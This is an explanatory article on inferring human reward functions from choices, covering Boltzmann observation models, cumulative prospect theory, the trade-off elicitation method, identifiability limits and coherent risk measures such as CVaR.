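# Modelling risk attitudes, prospect theory and cognitive biases when inferring human rewards

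## What is reward inference, and why do risk and bias mislead it?

Reward inference is the estimation of what a person wants from their choices. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome or course of behaviour, with higher numbers for those the person wants more. Engineers use reward inference because reward functions are hard to write by hand. A driver can show how she likes a car to merge, and can say which of two merges she preferred, but she would struggle to say how much narrower a gap she would accept to save a second. When the evidence consists of demonstrations, the method is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which derives behaviour from a given reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, fits a reward function to people's judgments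 about which of two answers is better.

Rewards cannot be observed directly from choices, so every method needs an observation model, which is an assumed probability of each choice given the person's reward. The usual model assumes that people aim for the highest average reward but sometimes make mistakes. Psychologists and economists have found that people depart from this model in systematic ways. They avoid some risks and seek others, and they dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. A method that does not model these patterns can wrongly attribute them to what the person values.

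### Inference through an observation model

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to derive a probability distribution over reward functions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan extended this approach to many other kinds of feedback in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) by treating each one as a choice from a set of options. For a comparison, the set contains the two behaviours shown, and for a demonstration, it contains every path the person could have taken. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen to do so rather than let it continue.

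The probability that the person picks option c from the set C is then

P(c | r) = exp(β · E[r(c)]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(c′)]), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

Here r is the reward function and E[r(c)] is the option's expected reward, the average over its possible results weighted by their probabilities. This is the Boltzmann model, also called noisy-rational. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. Bayes' rule turns the choice into evidence about the reward:

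P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r).

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) introduces its work on human-robot collaboration with a choice between 100 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 130 dollars. Suppose a learner takes the first prize to be worth 100 units to the person, gives equal probability to the second being worth 130 or 110 units, and sets β to 0.1. If the second prize is worth 130, the gamble has an expected reward of 104, and the formula gives a 40% chance that the person takes the sure option. If it is worth 110, the gamble's expected reward is 88 and that chance rises to 77%. When the person takes the sure 100 dollars, the learner updates the probability of the 110-unit value from 50% to 66%. After ten such choices in a row, the odds in favour of that value are more than 600 to one.

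The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion also depends on the observation model. People who value the second prize at 130 dollars often take the sure 100 dollars anyway.

The Boltzmann model has some theoretical backing. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the maximum-entropy (least committal) distribution for a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises another derivation, in which β measures how much effort a person can spend finding out which actions are good. The model's popularity probably owes more to convenience. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that expected utility theory rests on the assumption of near-optimal choice, and that the theory in turn supports algorithms that scale and generalise. According to *Partial Identifiability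 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms assume optimal behaviour, Boltzmann-rational behaviour or a closely related model called maximum causal entropy. A fixed β was still the norm in RLHF when Horter, Markham and colleagues reviewed the practice in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

### Expected utility

Expected utility theory, the classical account of choice under risk, values a gamble at

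U = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u is the person's utility function. Probabilities enter as they are, so a person's whole attitude to risk lies in the bend of u, the utility curvature. A straight line means risk neutrality, and a risk-neutral person takes the gamble, since 104 beats 100. A concave function, which flattens as the amounts grow, means risk aversion. If u(x) = x^ρ, the person switches to the sure 100 dollars once ρ falls below about 0.85.

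The Boltzmann model is expected utility plus noise, with the reward in place of u. If the rewards equal the dollar amounts, the probability of taking the gamble is 1/(1 + exp(−4β)), which is 50% at β = 0 and rises towards 100% as β grows. No permitted value of β makes the sure option more likely. More generally, Kwon and colleagues note that when a person reliably picks the worse option, the closest the model can come is a uniform distribution over all the options. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if the model cannot explain behaviour even when the reward is known, nobody can invert it to recover the right reward.

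### Cumulative prospect theory

In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised their 1979 theory into cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a descriptive alternative to expected utility. In CPT, people value gains and losses instead of final wealth, and they multiply those values by decision weights instead of probabilities.

Gains and losses need a dividing line, the reference point, which often lies at what the person already has. With x measured from that point, the value function is

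v(x) = x^α for x ≥ 0, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for x < 0.

An exponent below 1 makes each further dollar matter less, in both directions. Loss aversion is the factor λ, by which a loss weighs more than an equal gain. (The original formula allows a separate exponent for losses, but the two estimates came out the same.)

The weighting function for gains is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and losses follow the same formula with δ in place of γ. For values of γ like the one Tversky and Kahneman found, the function raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones.

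The last step, which gives CPT its name, is to transform cumulative probabilities. The 1979 version transformed the probability of each outcome separately, so it could rank a gamble above another that was at least as good in every respect. In CPT, the decision weight of a gain is w(probability of doing at least this well) minus w(probability of doing strictly better). For losses, CPT accumulates probabilities starting from the worst outcome. The value of the whole gamble is V = Σ πᵢ · v(xᵢ), where πᵢ are the decision weights.

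The median estimates in 1992 were 0.88 for the exponent, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. They came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who completed three one-hour sessions of choices between gambles and sure amounts. The raw answers show the effect of the weighting function. The students' median price for a 5% chance of 100 dollars was 14 dollars, well above its expected value, while their median price for a 95% chance was only 78 dollars. To accept a gamble with an even chance of losing 100 dollars, they required a median possible gain of 202 dollars. Tversky and Kahneman put more weight on the qualitative pattern than on the parameters, and figures from 25 students may not suit drivers or annotators, but engineers have used them widely.

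With these numbers and a reference point of zero, the sure 100 dollars has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. The prize of 130 dollars has a value of about 72.5, and the decision weight on a probability of 0.8 is about 0.61, so the gamble is worth about 44. CPT therefore predicts that this person takes the sure option. The gamble is worth as much to her as a sure 74 dollars, and the prize would have to rise to about 176 dollars to make the two options equally attractive. Nearly all of this gap comes from the probability weighting. If she had used the true probability of 0.8, the gamble would have been worth 58.0, compared with 57.5 for the sure option, and she would have taken the gamble.

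The rest of the theory deals with losses and with gambles that have more outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate it with a game in which a player rolls a die, wins that number of dollars if it is even and loses that number if it is odd. On average, the player wins 50 cents. Each gain has a probability of one sixth, or 0.167, but the decision weights are 0.24 for winning six dollars, 0.10 for four and 0.08 for two. The cumulative rule gives the extra weight to the extreme outcomes, among losses as well as gains. With losses multiplied by λ = 2.25, the game has a value of about −1.4, so the player declines it.

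Changing only the reference point can reverse a prediction. Suppose the person already regards 100 dollars as hers, or somebody has promised her 130. The dollars on offer are the same in each row below.

| Reference point | Value of the sure 100 | Value of the gamble | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 57.5 | 44.0 | sure option |
| 100 dollars | 0 | −21.2 | sure option |
| 130 dollars | −44.9 | −41.9 | gamble |

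In the last row, the sure option has become a certain loss of 30 dollars, and the person gambles to avoid it. Tversky and Kahneman offer no formal theory of how people settle on a reference point, so anyone who applies CPT has to supply one.

### What the risk-neutral learner gets wrong

When the reference point is zero, the person takes the sure 100 dollars over an 80% chance of 130 dollars. A learner that assumes risk-neutral choice (and, for now, no noise) infers that the reward of 100 dollars exceeds 0.8 times the reward of 130 dollars. It therefore concludes that the reward of 130 dollars is less than 1.25 times the reward of 100 dollars, although the amount of money is 1.3 times as large.

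The learner's inference is wrong even allowing for the fact that extra money matters less the more one has. On her own curved value function, the ratio of the value of 130 dollars to that of 100 is 72.5 to 57.5, or about 1.26, which is less than 1.3 but still above 1.25. An expected-utility maximiser with a sufficiently curved utility function could have a ratio below 1.25, so the same inference could be correct for someone else. Here, the learner has mistaken the way she treats an 80% chance for a low valuation of the prize.

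Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied this confusion in simulation. A robot moved among pedestrians, and each of its possible actions had a range of outcomes, including collisions. Artificial users compared pairs of actions, some using expected utility and others using CPT with the 1992 parameters or stronger ones. Two learners, one assuming expected utility and the other CPT, then fitted rewards to the comparisons. When the users followed CPT, the CPT learner's regret (the value lost by acting on what it had learned) fell with more data, while the expected-utility learner's stayed high. The expected-utility learner did better when the users followed expected utility, because the CPT learner needed more data to fit extra parameters that brought no benefit.

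That experiment involved no people, and the CPT learner had the same functional form as the users it did well on. The result is therefore evidence about how much a mismatch hurts the learner, but not about how closely people resemble CPT. One small technical oddity is that Tung and colleagues put the 1992 parameter value of 0.61 into a different weighting formula, from the economist Drazen Prelec, even though parameters do not carry over unchanged between formulas. With that value, Prelec's formula gives a probability of 0.8 a weight of 0.67, while the 1992 formula gives it 0.61.

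### Noise averages out and bias does not

The Boltzmann model allows for error, and if that error is random, a large enough record of choices lets a learner correct for it. For example, a person who values the two prizes at exactly 100 and 130, and who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1, takes the gamble about 60% of the time. A learner that knows β and the value of the first prize can use that share to estimate the value of the second. Its estimate is typically off by two or three dollars after 100 repetitions of the choice, and by about 25 cents after 10,000.

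If the person with the 1992 parameters has the same noise, her choices follow the Boltzmann formula applied to the values 57.5 and 44, and she takes the gamble about 21% of the time. The risk-neutral learner, still using β = 0.1, then estimates that the second prize is worth 108 dollars. More data narrows the uncertainty around 108 but doesn't move the estimate towards 130. Changing β doesn't help much either, because every positive β gives an estimate below 125 as long as she takes the gamble less than half the time.

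The mistake also affects decisions that involve no risk. Suppose an assistant can guarantee her the larger prize instead of the smaller one for a fee of 20 dollars. She would be 10 dollars better off after the fee. Under the learned reward, however, the improvement is worth only 8 dollars, so the assistant would decline.

Horter and colleagues note that a fixed β assumes all departures from the reward are uniform random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already objected to this assumption, using the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict that person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values. Their alternative includes the bias in the observation model and infers it together with the preferences. In one of their examples,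 an agent goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A learner that allows only for noise infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. Their learner, which allows for temptation by nearby options, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, a modest figure that is reasonable after three observations.

CPT does not describe biases that act on a person's beliefs, such as anchoring and overconfidence. Anchoring is the pull of a starting value on an estimate. The standard demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which traced "systematic and predictable errors" to mental shortcuts. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Moore and Healy's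 *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) separated three forms of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly placing oneself above others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Either bias can corrupt an inferred reward. When an annotator's scores drift towards a number already on the screen, that number looks like a judgment of quality. A driver who overrates her chance of making a yellow light looks like someone who cares little about collisions.

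How much harm a wrong model does is an empirical question. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that in some of their simulations the learner would have done better to ignore the choices and keep its prior. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved that for one class of biases, no record of behaviour, however long, reveals whether the bias is present. They consider a user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, but misperceives some of those results at a fixed rate. Suppose an option succeeds half the time and the user remembers 40% of its failures as successes. To her it seems to succeed 70% of the time, and she acts exactly as an unbiased user would if the true rate were 70%. An observer who sees only her actions can do no better than guess which is the case.

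The proof depends on the observer not knowing the real success rates. In the choice between $100 and an 80% chance of $130, the learner knows the probabilities and can vary them between questions.

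## Can reward, utility curvature and probability weighting be told apart?

A learner needs to vary the probabilities because a single answer fits many explanations. Suppose someone says that a 50% chance of 100 dollars, and otherwise nothing, is worth 42 dollars to her. A power utility x^ρ with ρ = 0.80 and undistorted probabilities gives that figure, since half of 100^0.8 is about 42^0.8. A straight-line utility also gives it if she follows the 1992 weighting function with γ = 0.61, because a probability of one half then has a decision weight of 0.42. Mixtures of curvature and weighting work just as well. With these formulas, the gamble is worth 42 dollars whenever

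1.25 · ρ ≈ γ + 1/γ − 1,

so the answer leaves the learner with a whole curve of possible parameter values. Four points on that curve give very different predictions for other gambles with a prize of 100 dollars.

| Exponent ρ | Weighting parameter γ | Value of a 50% chance | Value of a 10% chance | Value of a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 (no weighting) | 42 | 5.6 | 88 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 42 | 13.7 | 76 |
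| 1.00 | 0.61 | 42 | 18.6 | 71 |
| 1.20 | 0.50 | 42 | 25.9 | 65 |

The bottom row fits her answer as well as the others do, even though its convex utility alone would make her seek risk. Asking her to value a 10% chance as well would tell these four rows apart. Among them, a value of 5 or 6 dollars means she has curved utility and no weighting, while 18 or 19 dollars means she has weighting and no curvature.

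The second question works this well only because the weighting formula has a single parameter. If the learner allows any weighting function, different people can give the same answers. The value c of a chance p of winning x solves u(c) = w(p) · u(x), and c stays the same if both u and w are raised to the power 0.8. Applying this change to the person in the third row of the table produces a second person, with concave utility and a different weighting function, who answers every single-prize question identically. Gambles with two prizes can tell these two people apart, because the decision weights on the prizes must add up to one. For an even chance of 100 or 50 dollars, the person with straight utility would value the gamble at 71 dollars and the person with concave utility at 74.

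### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to use two-prize gambles so that the weights drop out. The questioner fixes a probability p, a starting amount x₀ and two reference amounts, r and a larger R. The person then names the amount x₁ that makes these gambles equally good:

- x₁ with probability p, otherwise r
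- x₀ with probability p, otherwise R

If π is her decision weight for p, her answer means that

π · [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − π) · [u(R) − u(r)].

In the next question, x₁ replaces x₀ and the respondent gives a new amount, x₂. The right-hand side has not changed, so the step from x₁ to x₂ must add as much utility as the step from x₀ to x₁. The analyst doesn't need to know π, only that it is positive and the same in both questions. Under CPT, π stays constant only if the amounts are all gains or all losses and the chain stays on one side of the reference amounts. Even the probability can be unknown. Wakker and Deneffe suggest using events such as the success of an operation, or just the word "probably".

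The researchers tried the method on 54 people, who imagined having one of two diseases without knowing which. One operation would give them five years of life with the first disease and six with the second. A new operation would give two years with the first disease, and participants had to say how many years with the second would make the two operations equally attractive. Each answer then replaced the six years in the next question. Among the 41 people whose answers the researchers kept, the values rose on average from 6 years to 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5. The steps between these values are equal in utility but grow longer in years, so each extra year adds less utility.

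The same people then answered conventional questions, which compare a gamble with a sure outcome. If they had followed expected utility, a sure 11.3 years would have been as good to them as a 25% chance of 31.5 years and a 75% chance of 6. The 20 people who answered this question (each with their own numbers from the chain) needed, on average, a 53.5% chance of the longer life to find the two options equally good. In a parallel experiment about investments, the average was 36%. A conventional analysis would imply that utility is much more curved for years of life than for money. But the trade-off answers showed similar curvature for both, so Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra caution about life came from departures from expected utility.

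The outcomes were hypothetical and the samples small. Wakker and Deneffe also suspect that people who have to answer with a probability pay too much attention to probabilities, which would inflate the 53.5%. The method is also demanding. Wakker and Deneffe discarded nine of the 54 people for inconsistent or missing answers, and four more because no lifespan was long enough to balance the last question. Each answer feeds into the next question, so errors accumulate, as the short guide *Wakker & Deneffe (1996) Tradeoff Method Help* also notes.

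Once the utility steps are known, the decision weights can be calculated. If four equal steps lead from x₀ to x₄, then x₁ has a quarter of the utility of x₄, so a probability that makes the gamble between x₄ and x₀ as good as a sure x₁ must have a decision weight of 0.25. In the investment experiment, the average answers imply a weight of 0.25 for a probability of 36% and a weight of 0.75 for a probability of 79%. Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, used this idea in a two-step procedure that assumes no formula for either function. He found concave utility for gains, convex utility for losses, and weighting functions consistent with earlier estimates that had assumed a formula. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000) found the same general shape of weighting for health outcomes, though with higher weights than in most studies of money. Measuring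 loss aversion takes a further step, because the basic chain never crosses from gains to losses. *Source‐dependence of utility and loss aversion*, by Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, ext
ends the trade-off method to do this, also without assuming a formula.

### Joint estimation

Few drivers or annotators will answer a chain of hypothetical gambles. The alternative is joint estimation: choose formulas for utility and probability weighting, put the resulting values into the Boltzmann model, and search for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Economists have long estimated preferences with this kind of model, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields. Joint estimation can use any mixture of questions and tolerates contradictory answers.

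Its weakness is that parameters can compensate for one another. The first and third rows of the table explain the answer of 42 dollars by curvature alone and by weighting alone. They predict 32 and 37 dollars for a 40% chance of 100 dollars, and 53 and 47 dollars for a 60% chance. These gaps are only about five dollars, compared with 13 dollars for a 10% chance. If the person's answers are equally noisy at every probability, a learner needs about six times as many questions near the middle as at 10% to separate the two explanations. Until it has them, a fit can move along the curve with hardly any loss of accuracy, raising its estimate of ρ while lowering its estimate of γ, or the reverse, so these shifts mean little.

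The rationality parameter β adds to the difficulty because it multiplies utilities, so the value that fits a person's choices depends on the scale of those utilities. Suppose the choice is between a sure 60 dollars and the 50% chance of 100. The two options differ by about 18 units under linear utility with probability weighting, but by only 6.6 units under the power utility. To predict the same choice frequency, the power-utility model needs a β about 2.7 times as large. If a learner fixes β at the wrong value, its estimate of curvature can therefore be wrong too.

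Well-chosen questions help more than additional data of the same kind. *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, by Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues, presents a method that adapts its questions to earlier answers, and tests it in simulation by recovering the functions that Abdellaoui had estimated for real people. A system that only observes behaviour can't choose the questions. If a driver never faces a small chance of a large loss, the system can learn little about how she weights such a chance.

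### Rabin's theorem and the size of the stakes

A learner that explains all risk aversion by utility curvature, leaving out probability weighting and loss aversion, will reach absurd results for money, as Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. By his calibration theorem, if a person maximises expected utility, her utility is a concave function of her total wealth, and she is even slightly risk averse over modest stakes, then she must be extremely risk averse over large ones.

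If someone would turn down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110 at every level of wealth, the next 110 dollars are never worth more to her than the last 100 she has. Because her utility is concave, those last 100 are worth at most 10/11 as much as her last 110. Each further 110 dollars is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the 110 before it. The sum of this series is bounded, so any gain, however large, is worth at most 11 times as much to her as the last 100 dollars she has.

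Similarly, for every 200 dollars she has already lost, losing the next 100 lowers her utility by at least 10% more, so losing 1,000 dollars lowers it over 12 times as much as losing 100. She would therefore turn down a 50-50 bet that could lose her 1,000 dollars, no matter how much she could win.

The person who values a 50% chance of 100 dollars at 42 dollars has the same problem. Suppose she would value it at 42 dollars however wealthy she was, and that her utility has the exponential form economists use for risk attitudes that do not change with wealth. A 50% chance of a billion dollars would then be worth about 106 dollars to her.

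A learner that fits only curvature to small gambles should therefore not use the result to predict choices about large ones. CPT avoids the absurdity by valuing each gamble afresh from the reference point. With the 1992 parameters, a person turns down the bet of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110, but accepts an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars once the possible gain exceeds about 2,740. Dropping expected utility is not enough on its own, however, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to it.

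According to Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Exercise*, Cox and Sadiraj defended expected utility against Rabin by arguing that the problem arises when utility depends on wealth, but not when it depends on income. This defence works for the power function in the table, which values a 50% chance of a million dollars at a reasonable $420,000. But it requires measuring every gamble from zero, which is effectively a reference point.

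### Outcomes without a known scale

Dollars and years are measured on known scales, but the outcomes in reward inference are usually states of the world whose reward is unknown. Suppose that a traveller can arrive at a meeting on time, arrive an hour late, or miss it. Let missing it have a reward of 0 and being on time a reward of 100, and assume that she does not distort probabilities. She says that arriving late for certain is as good as a gamble with a 71% chance of being on time and a 29% chance of missing the meeting. If she is risk-neutral, arriving late has a reward of 71. If her utility is the square root of reward, it has a reward of about 50, since √50 is about 71% of √100. Any other reward between 0 and 100 would also fit her answer, given a suitable utility function.

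More gambles over the same outcomes can't separate reward from utility curvature, because choices depend on the two only through the combined quantity U(o) = u(r(o)), the utility of the reward of outcome o. If the rewards are transformed by any increasing function and u undoes the transformation, every choice stays the same. A learner can still separate probability weighting from U. Wakker and Deneffe point out that their method works for outcomes that are not numbers, as long as there are enough of them to find the required matches.

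This doesn't matter for an assistant that only chooses among risky routes to the same meeting and is meant to choose as the traveller would, because it needs only U. The split matters once the assistant has to add rewards. Suppose it plans two trips and can either have her arrive late for both meetings or have her be on time for one and miss the other. If late arrival has a reward of 71, being late twice is better, with a total reward of 142 against 100. If late arrival has a reward of 50, both plans total 100.

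In the same example, her choice between the two plans can supply the missing scale. Neither plan involves risk, so the choice depends on the rewards but not on her attitude to risk. If she is indifferent, the reward for being late is 50, and her answer about the 71% chance must then reflect curvature. This holds only if rewards add over time, which methods for learning utility functions from decisions made over many steps also assume. The assumption can fail, for example, if missing one meeting matters less when she makes a good impression at the other.

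Direct ratings could also provide a scale. Wakker and Deneffe distrust them as a measure of utility because a person's ratings could be any increasing transformation of the utilities that govern her choices between gambles. A learner that treats the ratings as rewards would interpret that transformation as her risk attitude, but her choices give no evidence that the ratings measure reward.

When choices between certain outcomes are noisy, their frequencies can show how far apart the rewards are. In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are proportional to the difference in reward. If the traveller picks on time over late 73% of the time, and late over missing the meeting 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 1 and 2. On a scale where missing the meeting is 0 and arriving on time is 100, arriving late then has a reward of 67. Reward models for language models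 get their scale in this way. But the result depends entirely on the assumed shape of the noise. If she makes more mistakes when two options are hard to compare, the model will make those options seem closer in value than they are.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result

All these methods assume something about how a person turns rewards into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner could conclude without any such assumption. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner knows what the person would do in every situation and looks for pairs that would produce that behaviour.

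Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, because the planner can be defined to produce that behaviour whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate planner-reward pairs.

- A planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else.
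- A planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function multiplied by −1.

The reward's sign can be flipped in realistic cases too. If a plausible planner and reward explain the behaviour, so does the opposite reward paired with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. As a result, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

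Choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when there are too many, does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The degenerate pairs are among the simplest by this measure, because a short program can build them from the behaviour itself, and flipping both signs adds almost nothing to a program's length. A realistic pair probably needs a longer program, since it has to specify, for example, why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about realistic pairs is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, and all comparisons of length depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. The theorem about arbitrary rewards does not depend on the conjecture or the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs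 "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation cannot supply.

CPT is an assumption of this kind, and it removes much of the problem. A person who follows CPT prefers more reward to less when outcomes are certain, so one reliable choice between sure outcomes rules out the flipped sign (as long as β is positive). A planner that ignores rewards corresponds to β = 0, which fits only random behaviour. The pair that rewards the person for whatever she does is harder to exclude. Someone who takes the sure 100 dollars may enjoy not gambling, and a reward for choosing safely explains her behaviour without any risk attitude. To rule this out, the learner must also assume that reward depends only on outcomes.

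Even then, the division between reward and utility curvature remains undetermined, and a free reference point adds further ambiguity. Moving the reference point can reverse a prediction, so a learner that may pick a new one for every choice can explain opposite decisions with the same rewards, and learns almost nothing about those rewards from either decision. Loss aversion is also ambiguous, because losses may hurt a person 2.25 times as much as equal gains please her, or she may overreact to losses that hurt only as much as equal gains please her. The loss-aversion factor λ belongs to the reward in the first case and to the planner in the second, but her choices are the same in both. Assuming CPT makes the problem tractable by excluding most planners, but it does not determine which of CPT's parameters describe mistakes.

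### Mistaken beliefs

The person who values a 50% chance of 100 dollars at 42 dollars could also be risk-neutral, not distort probabilities, and believe that the chance is 42%. If she believes that a stated 10% chance is really 18.6%, she again matches the third row of the table. For gambles with one prize, any weighting function can be reinterpreted as a pattern of beliefs about the probabilities. This explanation is implausible when the questioner rolls a fair die in front of her, but it is often the more natural one on the road or in a market, where nobody announces the probabilities. For example, an investor may hold few shares because she fears losses or because she expects poor returns.

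The confusion gets worse if the value of an outcome depends on the event that produces it. Wakker and Deneffe note that choices then reveal only the product of an event's probability and the utility attached to it. For example, always carrying an umbrella could mean that someone thinks rain is likely or that she hates getting wet. The trade-off method can still measure the shape of utility within each event, because beliefs cancel out in the same way as decision weights, but it cannot recover the beliefs themselves.

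To infer either rewards or beliefs, a learner has to assume the other. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve. They could do so because the server clearly wants to win the game. Most work instead estimates rewards by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Any false belief then appears in the estimate as a preference. According to Rawat and Rust, even methods that never estimate the probabilities make this assumption implicitly.

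### What current identification results cover

Rawat and Rust's survey also shows that behaviour alone does not identify rewards, even when people are unbiased. In a problem with ten states and three actions in each, behaviour supplies 20 independent choice probabilities, but the reward function has 30 unknown values. Even a researcher who knows the person's beliefs and discount rate must also assume a formula for the reward or know the reward of one action in every state. In a study of serialised fiction, for example, the researchers set the reward of quitting to zero. A model with a wrong assumption of this kind can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and mispredict only when the environment changes.

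A second environment can replace some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can recover a person's rewards up to a constant after seeing them act in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. The question about the 10% chance works on the same principle. But the proof assumes the observer knows the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds for any number of environments because their learner doesn't know the planner. Rawat and Rust write that relatively little work addresses how to infer the rewards of people with limited rationality, or how to tell a failure to optimise from an irrational belief. CPT is part of this little-studied area, and it adds a weighting function and a reference point to a problem that already has too little data.

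A learner that cannot tell the explanations apart can take all of them into account when it acts. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the data. They propose choosing the action whose worst-case loss across all of these is smallest. Suppose an assistant knows only that a person answered 42 dollars, and it can buy her a 10% chance of 100 dollars for 12 dollars. Across the four rows of the table, buying loses her at most 6.4 dollars in value, while declining can lose her 13.9, so the assistant buys. The rule covers only the explanations on its list, so if she has simply overestimated the odds and the list leaves that out, the worst case will be wrong.

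## How can a learner infer risk aversion with coherent risk measures?

Coherent risk measures model a risk-averse person as someone who judges each action by its expected cost (reward with the sign reversed) under the least favourable of several probability distributions. A learner can estimate this set of distributions from the person's behaviour without choosing a formula for utility or probability weighting.

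### The axioms and conditional value-at-risk

A risk measure ρ turns an uncertain cost Z into one number, and a person who follows it picks the action with the lowest number. Expected cost is the simplest example. Artzner and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 1999, called a risk measure coherent if it satisfies four axioms for all uncertain costs Z and Z′:

- Monotonicity: if Z never exceeds Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
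- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost a adds exactly a, so ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for every λ ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so holding two risks together is never worse than the sum of holding each alone.

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) notes that some familiar measures fail these tests. Value-at-risk, the loss that a person will not exceed in, say, 95% of cases, is not subadditive. Two independent risks that each carry a 4% chance of losing 100 dollars each have a value-at-risk of zero, but their combined value-at-risk is 100 dollars, because the chance of at least one loss is nearly 8%. The entropic risk measure, which corresponds to exponential utility, fails positive homogeneity. Coherent measures satisfy that axiom and so avoid Rabin's absurd results.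 For example, someone who treats her chance of losing a 50-50 bet as 55% turns down a loss of 100 dollars against a gain of 110, but she accepts a possible loss of 1,000 once the gain exceeds about 1,222.

The standard coherent risk measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). At level α, it is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases, so at α = 100% it equals the expected cost. Suppose a driver follows a car that brakes 10% of the time. If she keeps a gap of u car lengths, her cost is u units for lost progress, plus another 40/u if the car ahead brakes.

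| Gap (car lengths) | Cost if the leader does not brake | Cost if it brakes | Expected cost | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 12.7 | 6.7 | 8.7 |

For a gap of 4 car lengths, the worst 25% of cases are the 10% in which the leader brakes and another 15% in which it does not, and their average cost is 8. A risk-neutral driver keeps a gap of 2, while a driver who minimises CVaR at 25% keeps a gap of 4.

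### Risk envelopes and Ellsberg's urns

A representation theorem gives every coherent risk measure the same form when the number of outcomes is finite:

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of Σ q(i) · Z(i).

Here Z(i) is the cost of outcome i, and P is a closed, convex set of probability distributions called the risk envelope. For CVaR at level α, the envelope contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its true probability. At α = 25%, the driver's envelope includes every braking probability from 0 to 40%. The least favourable is 40%, at which a gap of 4 has an expected cost of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 14 = 8, as in the table. A person whose envelope contains only the true distribution is risk-neutral, while one whose envelope contains every distribution considers only the worst outcome.

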